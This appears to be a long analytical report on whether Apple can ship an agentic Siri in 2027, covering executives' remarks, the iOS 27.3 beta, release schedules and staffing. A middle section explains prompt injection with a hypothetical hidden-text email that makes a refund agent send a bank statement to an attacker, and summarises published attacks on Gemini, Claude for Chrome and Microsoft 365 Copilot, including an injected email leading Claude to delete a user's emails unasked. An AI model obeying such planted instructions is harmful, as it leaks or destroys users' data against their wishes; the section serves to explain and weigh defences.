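The public record supports only part of this account. At WWDC in June 2026, Rechsteiner notes, Federighi called privacy in AI "non-negotiable". At the 2025 conference, he had said that the delayed Siri features "needed more time to reach our high-quality bar". Both statements are cautious, but any senior Apple executive might have made them, so they are weak evidence of what he personally thinks. The older story that he rejected Rockwell's plea for more AI because the technology was too unpredictable fits the account better, though it also came from press reports, not Federighi himself.

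Gurman's description is the only source for his worries about jobs and society, and the retellings don't explain which jobs he has in mind. These worries are also the weakest reason to hold Siri back, because Dots, Muse and Grok Bot are already available and a later Siri would probably spare very few jobs. Apple's reach could still make a difference, since an agent built into the iPhone would spread faster than one people have to seek out.

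"Non-negotiable" sets a condition on how Apple builds AI but doesn't rule out any particular product or date. At the same conference, Apple announced Siri AI, which searches a user's messages, emails and photos. In *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence*, published in Scientific American the next day, Sullivan (2026) pointed out that an assistant running errands across apps needs deep access to personal data, which Apple had walled off for years. Federighi was in charge of the software that gave Siri this access. Whatever his doubts, he had already accepted a large increase in the data Siri can use, on the condition that it stayed on the device or on servers Apple says it cannot look into.

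A software chief who is hard to persuade is useful when a mistake could expose people's private messages. But if colleagues give up because they are tired rather than convinced, Apple loses their proposals and their objections, including any objection that it is moving too slowly.

### Ternus's public remarks, September to November 2026

Ternus spoke about AI in public at least four times in his first ten weeks as chief executive, each time without expressing the impatience that Gurman later reported.

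The first was a long interview with Mouloud Achour of the French programme Clique, which came out on the weekend of 19 September. *John Ternus talks CEO offer, AI potential, more in new interview* (Christoffel, 2026) dates the recording to the week before. *Apple CEO John Ternus Says Siri AI Is ‘Not Designed to Be* (Blake, 2026) quotes his main remark about Siri, that it is "not designed to be your friend" and will resist attempts to form a relationship with it. Ternus was answering a question about people who treat AI as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. The remark addresses one of the social effects that reportedly worry Federighi, but it has little to do with agents, because software can pursue a refund for three weeks without acting as the user's friend.

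In another interview in mid-October, he argued that Siri need not be the most intelligent assistant. He gave a third to Steven Levy of Wired after Apple's MacBook Pro event in Los Angeles at the end of the month. Levy raised the common opinions that Apple is hopelessly behind on Siri or that it is cleverly sitting out the spending on the most advanced models. Ternus accepted neither. "Everyone has an opinion. I really like where we're at," he replied, according to *Apple’s New CEO Isn’t Worried About Siri Falling Behind on AI* (Blake, 2026). He added that Apple doesn't want to ship "AI for AI's sake" and that customers shouldn't have to think about whether AI or ordinary software did something for them.

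Ternus made his most relevant remarks on 2 November, when analysts on his first earnings call asked about the shift towards consumer agents such as Muse. Herrera (2026), in *Apple's new CEO sees early wins, but the honeymoon is over*, reports that Ternus called Siri "primarily request-based today" but said its architecture had room for more. Ternus described agentic features as "promising tools for users" but warned that people need to know exactly what they are letting an agent access. The word "promising", which appeared unattributed in coverage of Gurman's newsletter, very likely comes from this call.

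The next day, AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026) gave a stricter version. It reported Ternus as saying that Apple wants Siri AI to offer agentic tools, but not until it can be sure users truly understand the risks. The date and subject suggest that both outlets were reporting the same answer from the earnings call. If so, they interpreted it differently. Herrera's account presents informed consent as a requirement for an agent, while AppleInsider presents it as a reason to wait. AppleInsider's headline adds that Apple must first be able to secure the tools.

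These conditions would delay a product by very different amounts. Apple could meet the mildest one with a clear permission screen listing what an agent can read and do. Making sure that hundreds of millions of people understand the risks could take years, and Apple may have no clear way to know when it had succeeded. Herrera quotes part of the answer directly, so that account is the better guide to what Ternus committed Apple to.

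### Whether public caution and private urgency conflict

The site iPhone in Canada published two headlines a week apart that seem to conflict. In the 1 November headline, Ternus "isn't worried" about Siri falling behind. The 8 November headline was *Apple’s New CEO Isn’t Satisfied With Siri’s AI Progress* (Quintet, 2026). Prior (2026), in *Apple (NASDAQ*, also contrasts the reported urgency in private with Ternus's composed manner on the earnings call, where he spoke of a "modern orchestrator-driven architecture" and of gradual expansion.

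Ternus's reported push and Apple's public caution are mostly compatible, because building an agent and releasing it are separate decisions. A chief executive can tell his software chief to start sooner and add engineers while insisting that nothing reaches customers until it is safe. Starting sooner can even leave more time for testing before a fixed release date. On the call, Ternus did not rule out an agent in 2027, and the reported instruction to "accelerate" does not require Federighi to drop a privacy rule.

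Chief executives also have ordinary reasons to sound calmer in public. An earnings call is a poor place to criticise a colleague, and talking up a future Siri might lead some customers to delay buying a phone. Apple has a particular reason to promise little because it settled a class action over Siri features it advertised long before they were ready. After the results, the investor Gene Munster wrote, "It's clear they don't want to talk about personalized agents."

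Ternus's remark "I really like where we're at" is harder to reconcile with the report. Gurman placed the private meeting in recent weeks, so Ternus may have said this to Levy within days of telling Federighi that Apple was too slow. He might have meant Apple's overall position, including its decision not to match its rivals' spending on models, rather than the pace of work on Siri. He might also have been more positive in public than he was in private, or the newsletter's sources might have exaggerated his frustration. His public remarks don't show which explanation is right, and they are weak evidence against the report because he would probably have said much the same whether or not it was accurate.

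A real conflict between speed and caution would arise over a deadline. Suppose Apple has an agent that works well in the spring of 2027 but still occasionally follows a hostile instruction, and the team wants another six months. Someone would have to choose between releasing it and waiting. Ternus's public and reported remarks don't show which he would choose. Federighi's "non-negotiable" comes closer to an answer, but it is about privacy, and an agent can keep data private from Apple and still be unsafe.

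### The argument that Siri need not beat ChatGPT

Ternus argued in October that Siri does not have to be the most intelligent AI because its biggest advantage lies elsewhere, according to *Apple says Siri doesn't need to beat ChatGPT*, an article by Amanda Caswell published in Tom's Guide on 16 October. If he is right, Apple can let others compete on raw ability, which is another reason not to hurry.

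The argument works well for an assistant. Someone who wants a hotel confirmation number needs software that can search their email, and a model's ability to prove theorems wouldn't help. For such requests, Siri's access to the phone's data is probably more useful than a smarter model in a separate app.

It works less well for an agent, because mistakes accumulate over a long task. An assistant that gets each step right 95% of the time will usually manage a request with one or two steps. At that rate, it will complete a ten-step task only about 60% of the time, if errors are independent and any one of them spoils the task. At 99% per step, the figure rises to about 90%. A good agent can notice and correct some of its errors, but that takes the kind of ability Apple would be choosing not to compete on. Siri would have to come fairly close to ChatGPT, though it would not have to beat it. In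 early November, Herrera wrote that Siri AI "has lagged well behind" the leading chatbots and the new personal agents.

Giving Siri access to more of a person's life can make it more useful, but it also means an attacker gains more by taking control of the assistant.

### How prompt injection works

Prompt injection is an attack that puts instructions meant to hijack an AI system into text the system reads. It works because a language model receives the user's request, the company's rules and the contents of an email as one stream of text, and has no reliable way to separate instructions from material to be read. Developers train models to ignore instructions in emails and webpages, but this only makes the attack less likely to succeed.

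An attacker could exploit an agent pursuing an airline refund by sending the user an email that looks like a reply from the airline. Below the visible message, in white text on a white background, the attacker writes that the claim requires proof of identity and that the agent should forward the user's most recent bank statement to a certain address. The agent opens the email because it is waiting for a reply. The instruction fits the task, so the agent finds the statement and sends it. The user sees nothing unusual and may not look at the thread until the refund fails to arrive.

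In 2025, Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection in 2022, described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of the three makes stealing data through prompt injection much harder. A refund agent needs all three, as does almost any agent that handles someone's correspondence.

Standing tasks add to the danger because an agent works through the inbox unprompted while its owner is asleep. A person who asks an assistant a question is usually looking at the screen and may notice if it does something odd. An attacker whose first email fails can also try again with a different one.

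### Tests on working products

Security researchers have shown that the attack works on a phone assistant much like Siri. In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair attacked Google's Gemini assistants, including the one on Android phones. They hid instructions in items such as calendar invitations and emails, then waited for the user to ask Gemini a harmless question, such as what was on the calendar that day. To answer, Gemini read the invitation and treated the hidden text as instructions.

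The team demonstrated 14 attack scenarios, including some in which Gemini opened a smart home's windows, switched on its boiler, started a video call or revealed the contents of emails. The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical risks to users, based on their own assessment of how likely and how severe each threat was, not on the share of attempts that succeeded. They told Google before publishing, and Google added protections. A large company with a strong security team had therefore released an assistant with these weaknesses, but it was able to reduce them without withdrawing the product.

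The AI company Anthropic is a better source for a success rate, because it tested a version of its Claude model that operates a web browser. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) describes 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without special protections, the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time. In one successful attack, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. Protections reduced the rate to 11.2%, still about one attack in nine.

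Those results are from August 2025, and models have improved a lot since. By November 2025, Anthropic was reporting that a simulated attacker that tried and combined several techniques succeeded about 1% of the time against its newer Claude Opus 4.5. The tests differed, so the drop from 11.2% to 1% is only a rough guide to progress. Anthropic wrote that 1% was still a meaningful risk. If a criminal sent one hostile email to a million people whose agents each had a 1% chance of obeying it, about 10,000 agents would obey. Apple has so many customers that even a much lower rate could produce a lot of victims.

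Federighi's reported concern about security is therefore well founded, but the speed of improvement weakens the case for a long wait. An agent that would have been reckless to release in mid-2025 might be reasonable to release in 2027 if it has both a better model and good defences around that model.

### What the defences cost

No single defence is enough, and each makes an agent less useful. The refund example shows how.

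| Defence | What it protects against | Cost to someone who wants a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation before an action | The agent sending or buying something the user would refuse | The claim waits until the user answers, and every follow-up is another interruption |
| Limited permissions | A hijacked agent reaching everything the user can reach | An agent that may write only to the airline gets stuck if an outside firm handles the claims |
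| Processing on the device | Other companies seeing or storing the user's data | A model small enough for a phone copes less well with a long or unusual dispute |

Confirmation is the simplest defence, but people get used to approving things. A request to approve "send reply to airline" looks the same whether or not a bank statement is attached. The request is useful only if it shows the recipient, the text and the attachments, and the user reads them. Someone who checks ten of these a day may question whether the agent is useful. Nassi, Cohen and Yair also found a way to exploit a user's replies. In some cases, they hid instructions for Gemini to act only after the user next typed a word such as "thanks", so a harmless reply triggered an action the user had never seen described. A separate approval screen that the model cannot write or skip would block that trick.

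Apple could reduce interruptions by having Siri ask for approval only before actions that are hard to undo. Siri could search for a receipt or check whether the airline has replied without asking, but would need approval to send a message or spend money. Dots already follow a similar rule for their unprompted research, which uses read-only tools. But a read-only agent can still leak private information. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office workers. A single email could cause Copilot to put private information in the web address of an image. When the user's software loaded the image, it sent that information to the attacker without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

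Narrower permissions can be quite effective if engineers build them in from the start. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes a system called CaMeL, in which the user's request alone determines the plan. One model turns the request into a short program before anything reads the emails. A second model extracts facts from the emails, such as a date or an amount, but cannot call tools or add steps. The system also tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks it from going to recipients the rules don't allow. On a standard set of office-style tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

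A loss of seven percentage points is small in exchange for a guarantee, but the loss would probably be larger for standing tasks. CaMeL plans before it reads, and the steps in a refund claim often depend on the airline's reply. If the reply asks for an unexpected form, the agent must either return to the user or change its plan because of a stranger's email, which the design is meant to prevent. When Anthropic first tested Claude in the browser, it took the blunter approach of blocking financial sites altogether. An agent with that restriction could submit the refund claim but couldn't check the user's bank account for the money.

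On-device processing is the defence that best fits Apple's public position, and it does the least against prompt injection. It limits who can see the user's data while Siri is working, but a model on the phone can still follow instructions in a hostile email, just as a model on a server can. It could then send the user's bank statement to an attacker, even if Apple never saw it. Apple could therefore keep its "non-negotiable" privacy promise in full and still release an agent that strangers can hijack.

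Apple also has a financial reason to keep work on the device. On the November earnings call, executives said there would be some usage limits on features that depend on AI running off the device, and the company listed the cost of expanding Siri AI among the pressures on its margins. An agent that checks an inbox all day would use far more computing than an assistant that answers a few questions. Moving the routine checks to the phone would save money, but a smaller model would then read strangers' emails, the step at which a prompt injection takes effect.

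The evidence supports releasing a restricted first version more than waiting for a complete solution. Siri could watch for the airline's reply, draft the next message, and ask before sending it, with a fixed screen showing exactly what would be sent and to whom. This would save less effort than the agent described in the newsletter, but it would let Apple learn how often attacks get through while a person still has a chance to stop them.

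## How far Siri is from being an agent

Even a restricted agent must be able to act inside other apps, and Siri AI can already do a fair amount of that. Given a request, it can find the relevant material on the phone and carry out several steps. Apple has shown far fewer features that would let Siri keep working on a task after it has answered.

### How Siri AI handles a request

Siri can use an app's functions directly only if the app's developer has declared them through App Intents, a framework introduced in iOS 16. Apple's documentation, *App Intents*, calls each declared action an intent and each type of content an entity. A music app might declare its songs and albums as entities and playing them as an intent. When the developer builds the app, Apple's tools describe these actions and content in a form Siri can use.

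In iOS 27, most actions also have to fit a schema, a template Apple has written for a common action such as sending a message. Apple groups the schemas into domains such as mail, photos and messages. Apple's *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* (2026), a session from the June developer conference, demonstrates this with a sample app called UnicornChat, in which the user asks Siri to message a contact named Glow for film recommendations.

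1. Siri interprets the words. It identifies the action, the app, the recipient and the text of the message.
2. It looks for the content. Siri needs a contact that matches "Glow". If an app adds its content to Spotlight, the system's search index, Siri can search by meaning, so a request for messages about movies can find one that mentions only a film's title. If the content is too large or changes too often to index, Siri passes the words to the app, which does its own search.
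3. It picks an action, in this case the schema for sending a message.
4. It fills in the details the schema requires and asks the user for anything missing.
5. The app sends the message using its own code, without opening on the screen. Some requests need confirmation first, so Apple's programming tools refuse to build an app that lets Siri send messages but not draft them.
6. The app returns the sent message to the system, which gives Siri a result to report.

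A request can also involve two apps. For "text my wife her plane ticket", the app holding the ticket exports it in a form the messaging app can accept. Siri can identify what "this message" refers to if the app has labelled what is on the screen. The system orchestrator coordinates the search index, the app functions and the AI models.

### The models behind Siri AI

Apple's research site describes five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, are a rough measure of its size.

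| Model | Where it runs | What Apple says about it |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | 3 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On Apple's more capable devices | 20 billion parameters, of which it uses 1 to 4 billion at a time; handles expressive voices and dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple chips | The main server model, built for speed and efficiency |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple chips | Creates and edits images |
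| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Private Cloud Compute, on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres | The most capable model, for "agentic tool use and complex reasoning" |

Apple's description does not specify which model would handle a simple request like the message to Glow. Longer tasks most likely go to Cloud Pro. "Agentic tool use" usually means that a model chooses and calls software functions while working on a request. A model can do that very well and still stop as soon as it has answered, so the term may not cover what Gurman reported, even though it sounds similar.

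### What the iOS 27.3 beta adds

Apple released the first test version of iOS 27.3 on 3 November, five days before Gurman's newsletter. MacRumors' *Everything New in the iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026) calls it the biggest update to iOS 27 since September. The main change for Siri is that developers no longer have to fit their apps into Apple's domains. *Siri AI's Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious* (Viticci, 2026) describes this as a major reversal for a mid-cycle update.

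Voorhees (2026) attended one of Apple's online sessions for developers and compares the released version of Siri with the beta in *Notes from Apple's Siri AI Labs*. In the released version, if an app does not fit a schema, Siri can use it only through a set phrase that includes the app's name. In the beta, developers can mark up to 40 of an app's own App Intents as tools, which Siri can call in response to an ordinary request. Someone waiting for a taxi could ask to "change the ride address" without naming the taxi app. Apple still told developers that schemas were their best option, because it had already made sure Siri could use them.

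The beta also introduces skills, which are text files that explain how to combine an app's actions. In Apple's example, someone asks Siri to send their favourite sneakers to their partner through a particular messaging app. Siri has to find the sneakers in a shopping app, identify the partner in Contacts and send the details. A skill can set the order of the steps, explain how to choose between similar actions and list what Siri should not do. According to Voorhees, skills can chain up to 32 tool calls, and Private Cloud Compute processes requests that use tools.

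Viticci found a component named "agentic planner" in the beta's code. It starts with only the names and descriptions of the available skills, then loads the full instructions for the one it needs. These instructions are for the current turn (the exchange in progress), according to the code. The planner therefore seems to work within a conversation, although beta code is not a complete guide to what Apple is building.

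Apple has started adding the new abilities to 15 of its own apps, including Mail, Calendar, Files and Safari. In one of Apple's examples, a user asks Siri to archive files that nobody has opened for more than a year. AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026) reports that developers testing the beta can already have Siri handle some tasks, and that wider control will follow.

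*Siri AI Open to “All” Developers* (Tsai, 2026) collects developers' first reactions, which were mostly enthusiastic. Greg Pierce had not expected the change until Apple's next developer conference, and Steve Troughton-Smith wrote that Apple had implemented "exactly what I was looking for". Anders Borum was also very happy with it but wanted a way to offer an action to Siri alone. Rui Carmo, who has no prospect of using Siri AI on an iPhone in the EU, found the announcement "vaguely insulting". These reactions are good evidence that developers will try the new tools, but they don't measure how often Siri completes a long request correctly.

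### Following up a refund over a week

The refund example illustrates what the beta leaves out. Suppose an airline cancels a flight on a Monday, handles claims by email and takes a week to pay. The third column below shows what the released Siri AI's features should allow, and the fourth what an agentic Siri would have to do.

| Day | Event | Siri AI in iOS 27.2 | An agentic Siri |
|---|---|---|---|
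| Monday | The airline cancels the flight | The user asks for the booking number, has Siri draft a claim, and sends it | The user asks Siri to get the money back and approves the claim it drafts |
| Wednesday | No reply | Nothing happens unless the user has set a reminder | Siri sees that the airline still has time to answer, and waits |
| Thursday | The airline asks for a receipt | The user reads the email and asks Siri to find the receipt and draft a reply | Siri reads the email, finds the receipt and asks permission to send it |
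| Saturday | The airline offers a voucher instead | The user reads the offer and asks Siri to draft a refusal | Siri recognises that a voucher is not a refund and asks whether to refuse it |
| Monday | The refund arrives | The user has to notice the payment | Siri finds the bank's email, tells the user and closes the task |

With iOS 27.3, the user could do Monday's work with one request if the airline's app offered a refund action. They would still have to notice each email and go back to Siri.

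### What an agentic Siri still needs

To get through that week, Siri would first need a stored goal, with a record of what the user wants, what Siri has done, which reply it is waiting for and when to stop. Apple has not shown anything like this. A reminder stores a line of text for a person to act on, and a skill contains instructions for handling a type of request, whoever makes it. Neither keeps track of one person's unfinished claim. The evidence that Apple wants this comes from Gurman's newsletter. *Apple Could Turn Siri AI Into an Autonomous Agent in 2027* (Levytam, 2026) summarizes the newsletter as describing a Siri that could keep pursuing tasks between conversations.

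Apple is further along with memory, since Siri can already recall past conversations. Siri can also search the user's email, which holds much of a refund claim's history. Knowing which memories still apply is harder. If the user said on Monday that a voucher would be fine but changed their mind on Tuesday, Siri should not accept one on Saturday.

An iClarified headline in early November reported that Apple was developing a "Memory Graph" to give Siri AI personal context. Apple has not announced it. The name suggests a store of linked facts, such as which receipt belongs to which trip, which would help with an expense claim. But it could store many details about someone's trips without recording that a claim was still open.

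Siri would also need to start working when the airline's email arrived or a deadline passed. Apple already has several of the components. Notify Me in Safari can check a webpage periodically, and the Shortcuts app can start a prepared routine at a set time or when an email arrives. Shortcuts also has an action that passes material to an AI model, and *iOS and iPadOS 27* (Viticci, 2026) lists Cloud Pro among the action's new options. A technically confident user could probably combine these so that a model read every email from the airline and drafted a reply. That would be a crude refund agent, but the user would have to anticipate the steps and build the routine in advance, which is most of the work an agent should take over.

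Apple also now lets an action run in the background past the previous 30-second limit and report its progress, according to Crosley's *App Intents in iOS 27*. Cassinelli's *WWDC26 Sessions* reproduces Apple's summary of a session that covered how such actions handle cancellation. This would help an app upload a large file, but when a task involves waiting three days for an airline, Siri should do nothing for most of that time and then resume where it left off. In June, a developer asked in a post titled *App Intents* on Apple's forum how an action could acknowledge a request and return its result minutes later. Apple did not answer on the thread.

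The beta makes the most progress in planning. Thirty-two tool calls should be more than enough for any single day of the refund claim, and the skills format lets a developer explain the usual order of steps. Recovery from errors is less certain. Siri can pass a skill's follow-up question to the user, but on Saturday it would have to recognise that a polite, helpful-looking email had not achieved the goal, and developers cannot write instructions for every such reply. Even if each call succeeded 99% of the time, a full chain of 32 would succeed only about 72% of the time unless Siri could correct its errors.

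Siri already has some of the permission controls an agent would need. Apps can require confirmation before an action, and iOS 27.2 lets users control which apps' information Siri can reach. These controls work well when the user has just asked for something and is looking at the screen. An agent working overnight would need a longer-lasting permission with narrower limits. For the refund, it might let Siri read the airline's replies and search for receipts until the claim closed, but require approval before Siri sent anything or accepted an offer. Apple has not shown such a permission, and prompt injection makes an overly broad one risky.

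Job listings are some further evidence that Apple intends to build these parts. Pandey (2026) reported on 20 November, in *Apple wants to turn Siri into your personal AI agent*, that new listings revealed plans for a personal agent that could complete complex tasks. Pandey compared it with Muse and ChatGPT Dots, both of which keep working between conversations. If that comparison is right, the agent will need a stored goal and a way to be woken. Completing complex tasks would not necessarily require either, because Siri could handle a complicated request in one session. The listings support Gurman's account of Apple's direction more directly than the earnings call did, since companies usually advertise jobs for work they intend to do. They are poor evidence of a release date, because Apple could be expanding an established team or hiring its first members.

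### How Siri AI compares with other assistants

No published test from 2026 appears to compare Siri AI with its rivals on the same tasks. Apple has published scores only against its own earlier models. Its in-house graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud's answers on 64.7% of text prompts and the 2025 server model's on 8.7%. AFM 3 Core won by a smaller margin, 45.6% to 23.3%. Overall satisfaction with text answers was about 10% higher for Cloud Pro than for AFM 3 Cloud.

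Apple released these figures while the models were still in testing. The large win over last year's model is good evidence of progress, but it is little help in judging how Siri compares with ChatGPT. Graders also judged qualities such as truthfulness and presentation, so a model could score well without being able to send the right receipt to the right airline.

The closest thing to a comparison is Viticci's September review, which called Siri AI "a breath of fresh air" but found its models subpar. He could not see it replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond simple factual questions. He thought Siri's advantages were that it is built into the device, can draw on personal context and can act in the apps people already use. He also wrote that Apple's models were vastly behind the leading ones on benchmarks, linking to a Reddit post about the cloud model. Even a careful benchmark of that model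 would not measure Siri's use of personal context or its ability to act in apps.

Viticci is a demanding judge. In a July column for MacStories, he called himself "too agent-pilled" from using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Someone who mostly sets timers and looks up hotel bookings might rate Siri AI much higher. His September verdict also predates the iOS 27.3 beta, which removed one of the limits he had described. But heavy users of agents are probably the right people to judge an agentic Siri, because they know how often long tasks go wrong.

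## Whether Apple can deliver an agentic Siri in 2027

To release an agentic Siri in 2027, Apple would have to build the missing parts, above all a stored goal and a way to wake Siri when something happens, on a schedule already under way. Observers disagree about whether it can. Gurman thinks it could, though 송 points out that Apple has announced neither an agent nor a date. In late November, Chawake (2026) accepted in *Apple's AI agent may arrive too late as rivals race ahead* that an agent was in the works but argued that Apple's slow release cycle could leave Siri behind.

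### How Apple builds a yearly release

Apple starts on a new version of iOS before it releases the previous one. In June 2026, three months before customers got iOS 27, MacRumors reported that Apple was testing products with iOS 28.

Apple builds most of a new iOS version in three eight-week stages, which mobiFlip's *Apple iOS 28* (2026) calls M1, M2 and M3. Engineers normally spend the first four weeks of each stage writing new features and the other four on "convergence", when they merge the features into the operating system and get them to work together. Apple shows the result at its June conference and releases it in September. iOS 27 spent 14 weeks in testing between those two dates.

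Gurman reported that for iOS 28, Apple gave engineers six weeks in the first stage to explore and write features, and only two for convergence. *Apple's iOS 28 Development Gets an Early Shake-Up* (Blake, 2026) reports that the next stage was due to start on 9 November, when Apple would begin deciding which features to keep. The other dates below are estimates that assume eight-week stages with no breaks.

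| Stage | Estimated dates | Writing features | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 14 September to 8 November 2026 | 6 weeks (usually 4) | 2 weeks (usually 4) |
| M2 | 9 November 2026 to 3 January 2027 | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| M3 | 4 January to 28 February 2027 | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |

The last two rows are uncertain in another way. iTouch.hu's *Az Apple újragondolja az iOS 28 és macOS 28 fejlesztési ciklusát* (2026), an article on a small Hungarian site, says Apple is not changing the structure of M2 and M3, whereas mobiFlip describes the new split as if it were now the rule. Blake cautions that Gurman's report does not establish what happens in the later stages or that Apple will test less overall.

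Engineers got 50% more time to write features in M1. If the other two stages didn't change, the total across all three rose from 12 weeks to 14, an increase of only about 17%.

### Whether the new schedule helps

Extra time for exploration helps more with an agent than with most features. A team can plan a new settings screen on paper, but it has to build a rough version of Siri and try it on real emails to find out whether it will distinguish an airline voucher from a refund. Employees reportedly like the change because they can test more ideas before committing to them.

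AI tools may also let engineers do more in those six weeks. Rechsteiner (2026) writes in *Apple stellt angeblich Entwicklung von iOS 28 um* that much better coding agents apparently made the new split possible. Kolacz attributes the idea to 9to5Mac, which was guessing at the cause. A 7 November headline on Kolacz's own site, iMagazine, reports that Apple is cutting its engineers' AI budgets, which would limit any such gain.

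The two weeks were taken from convergence, and an agentic Siri would probably need more convergence time than most features. It would have to work with Mail, notifications, background activity and permissions, and a fault in any of them could make it send the wrong thing to the wrong person. Problems that engineers don't find in M1 will still be there in M2. *How Apple Hopes to Eliminate Those Annoying iPhone Bugs* (Meyer, 2018) reported that Apple relaxed its iOS schedule in 2018 to reduce bugs. This time the extra weeks go to new features. Apple may be able to manage that if iOS 27 has left it with a more stable base. Before iOS 27's release, MacRumors noted comparisons with Snow Leopard, the 2009 Mac operating system that people remember mostly for its fixes.

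Ternus's push probably also came too late to affect M1 much. The six weeks of exploration ended around 26 October, according to the estimated dates. Gurman placed the meeting with Federighi "in recent weeks", so it probably happened near the end of that period or later. Engineers may already have been exploring an agent, but if Ternus was asking for something new, they would have to fit it into M2 or M3, when Apple is narrowing its list.

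It is unclear exactly what Ternus asked for. Reece (2026), a software developer, reprinted the passage describing how Ternus pushed Federighi at the meeting to "accelerate the company's road map". The passage has no quotation marks around "accelerate", so the word appears to be Gurman's, although many retellings quote it as Ternus's. A road map can cover several years, so accelerating it need not mean adding an agent to iOS 28.

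Work on Siri will also have to compete for engineers with the rest of the release. In May, Gurman wrote that the 2027 updates were shaping up to be "far more significant" than those of 2026. On 25 November, MacRumors reported, citing several of its own sources, that iOS 28 would bring major changes to notifications. Better notifications could help an agent that has to ask for approval, though nothing links the two projects.

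Reece is more hopeful about 2027 because Apple's licence for Gemini should let Siri improve as Google's models do. Better models would help Siri make fewer mistakes in long tasks, but Apple would still have to build a place in its own software for Siri to store an unfinished refund claim.

### Federighi's planning horizon

Rechsteiner summarizes reports that Federighi plans 12 to 18 months ahead. That is not much of an obstacle to a release in 2027, because even a 12-month plan starting from the newsletter's date would run to November 2027, two months after iOS 28 is due.

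Long-term software planning matters especially when an agent depends on other departments. Hardware engineers have to decide how much memory an iPhone will have long before it goes on sale, and on-device models need a lot of memory. If the software chief can't tell them what Siri will need in 2029, they have to guess. The same goes for the servers that an always-on agent would need.

A short planning horizon is easier to defend for Siri's features. A detailed three-year plan from 2023 would hardly have anticipated Dots, Muse or Grok Bot. Apple would probably do best with a long-term plan for chips and servers and a short-term one for the features that run on them.

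### Rockwell's position

The more immediate doubt is whether Mike Rockwell, who has run the rebuilding of Siri since March 2025, will stay. Gurman wrote on 8 November that Rockwell "continues to seriously consider stepping down" and could leave Apple in 2027, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Siri Boss May Leave* (2026). Gurman called the possible move a major blow. Gurman first reported in April that Rockwell was thinking of leaving, so Rockwell has been weighing the decision for at least seven months. No report of a decision seems to have appeared by early December.

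Two people could take over: Amar Subramanya, who already runs the teams that build Apple's models, and Sebastien Marineau, who reports to Federighi. Rechsteiner writes that some inside Apple reportedly see Marineau as Federighi's eventual successor. MacRumors expects one of the two to get the job, while Rechsteiner and 凤凰网's *古尔曼：苹果Siri负责人考虑明年卸任，或离开公司* (2026) expect them to divide it. A split would complicate work on an agent, because the model that chooses the next step and the software that carries it out have to fit together closely.

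Rockwell's reported history with Federighi makes a departure easier to believe. 董's *秘密会议、高管出局、押注谷歌Gemini* summarizes Bloomberg's June 2026 account of how Rockwell got the Siri job. He had wanted to run all of Apple's AI work and report to Cook, but Federighi insisted that he take only Siri and report to him. Rockwell also wanted a promotion to senior vice president and didn't get it. He thought Federighi lacked urgency and had been slow to see how much AI mattered, which is close to the complaint Gurman now attributes to Ternus. If Rockwell leaves, Ternus may lose the Siri executive most likely to agree with him.

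The date of any departure by Rockwell would matter a great deal, because a successor who took over in January would inherit M3 and the preparations for June. The first version of an agentic Siri could already be out if he left after September.

Other staffing news is mildly encouraging. Apple recently laid off some Siri employees, but they worked on older systems, not the AI behind the rebuilt assistant, according to *Apple Reportedly Cuts Siri Jobs Tied to Older Infrastructure* (Levytam, 2026). Together with the job listings for a personal agent that Pandey found, this suggests that Apple is moving money towards the new Siri.

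Pressure from Apple's chief executive has not produced quick results before. According to 董's summary, Cook became more involved in AI than in any product of the previous decade and told Federighi and other executives to pull themselves together. Siri AI still reached customers about 18 months after Rockwell took over. If an agent took as long from November 2026, it would arrive in the spring of 2028. Apple could well be faster this time because it is extending a working system rather than replacing a broken one, but the earlier timeline is a reason to doubt that it will finish an agent by September 2027.

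### Yearly releases and updates during the year

Chawake's criticism of Apple's release cycle reflects a real difference between Apple and its rivals. Dots, Muse and Grok Bot run in the cloud, so their makers can change them at any time. SpaceXAI took Grok Bot from a test version to version 1.0 in under three months. Blake reported that Meta added "spaces", custom screens that Muse builds from a description, about two months after launching the agent. If Apple released large features only in September, a feature that was ready a month late would have to wait another eleven months.

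But Apple also releases some large features after September. It released iOS 27.2 six weeks after iOS 27 and had a near-final iOS 27.3 six weeks later, with bigger changes to Siri's abilities than iOS 27.2 brought. A late feature can also slip by one update instead of a year. According to mobiFlip's *iOS 27.3* (2026), Apple removed a redesigned Health app from the test version of iOS 27.2 and put it into the next update. Apple could also, in principle, improve Siri's most capable models without an iOS update, because they run on servers.

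This answers much of the criticism for features Apple fully controls, but it is less persuasive for an agent that has to work in other companies' apps. Developers could begin testing the new Siri tools in November, but according to 송 they cannot submit apps that use them to the App Store until spring. An airline that wanted to let Siri handle refunds would therefore wait months, even though Apple had moved quickly. According to *Ternus baut Apple um*, an article on the German site MacTechNews, Ternus reportedly wants to release new hardware when it is ready, not on a fixed spring and autumn schedule. No one has reported the same change for iOS.

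### When iOS 27.3 arrives

The two reported dates for Siri's new abilities mostly refer to different features. 송, drawing on Gurman and other outlets, dates iOS 27.3 and Siri's new actions in Apple's own apps to December 2026. Deeper integration with other companies' apps would follow in spring 2027, perhaps in iOS 27.5 or 27.6. But AppleInsider put "Spring 2027" in a headline about Siri's control of Apple's apps, which is hard to reconcile with 송's account.

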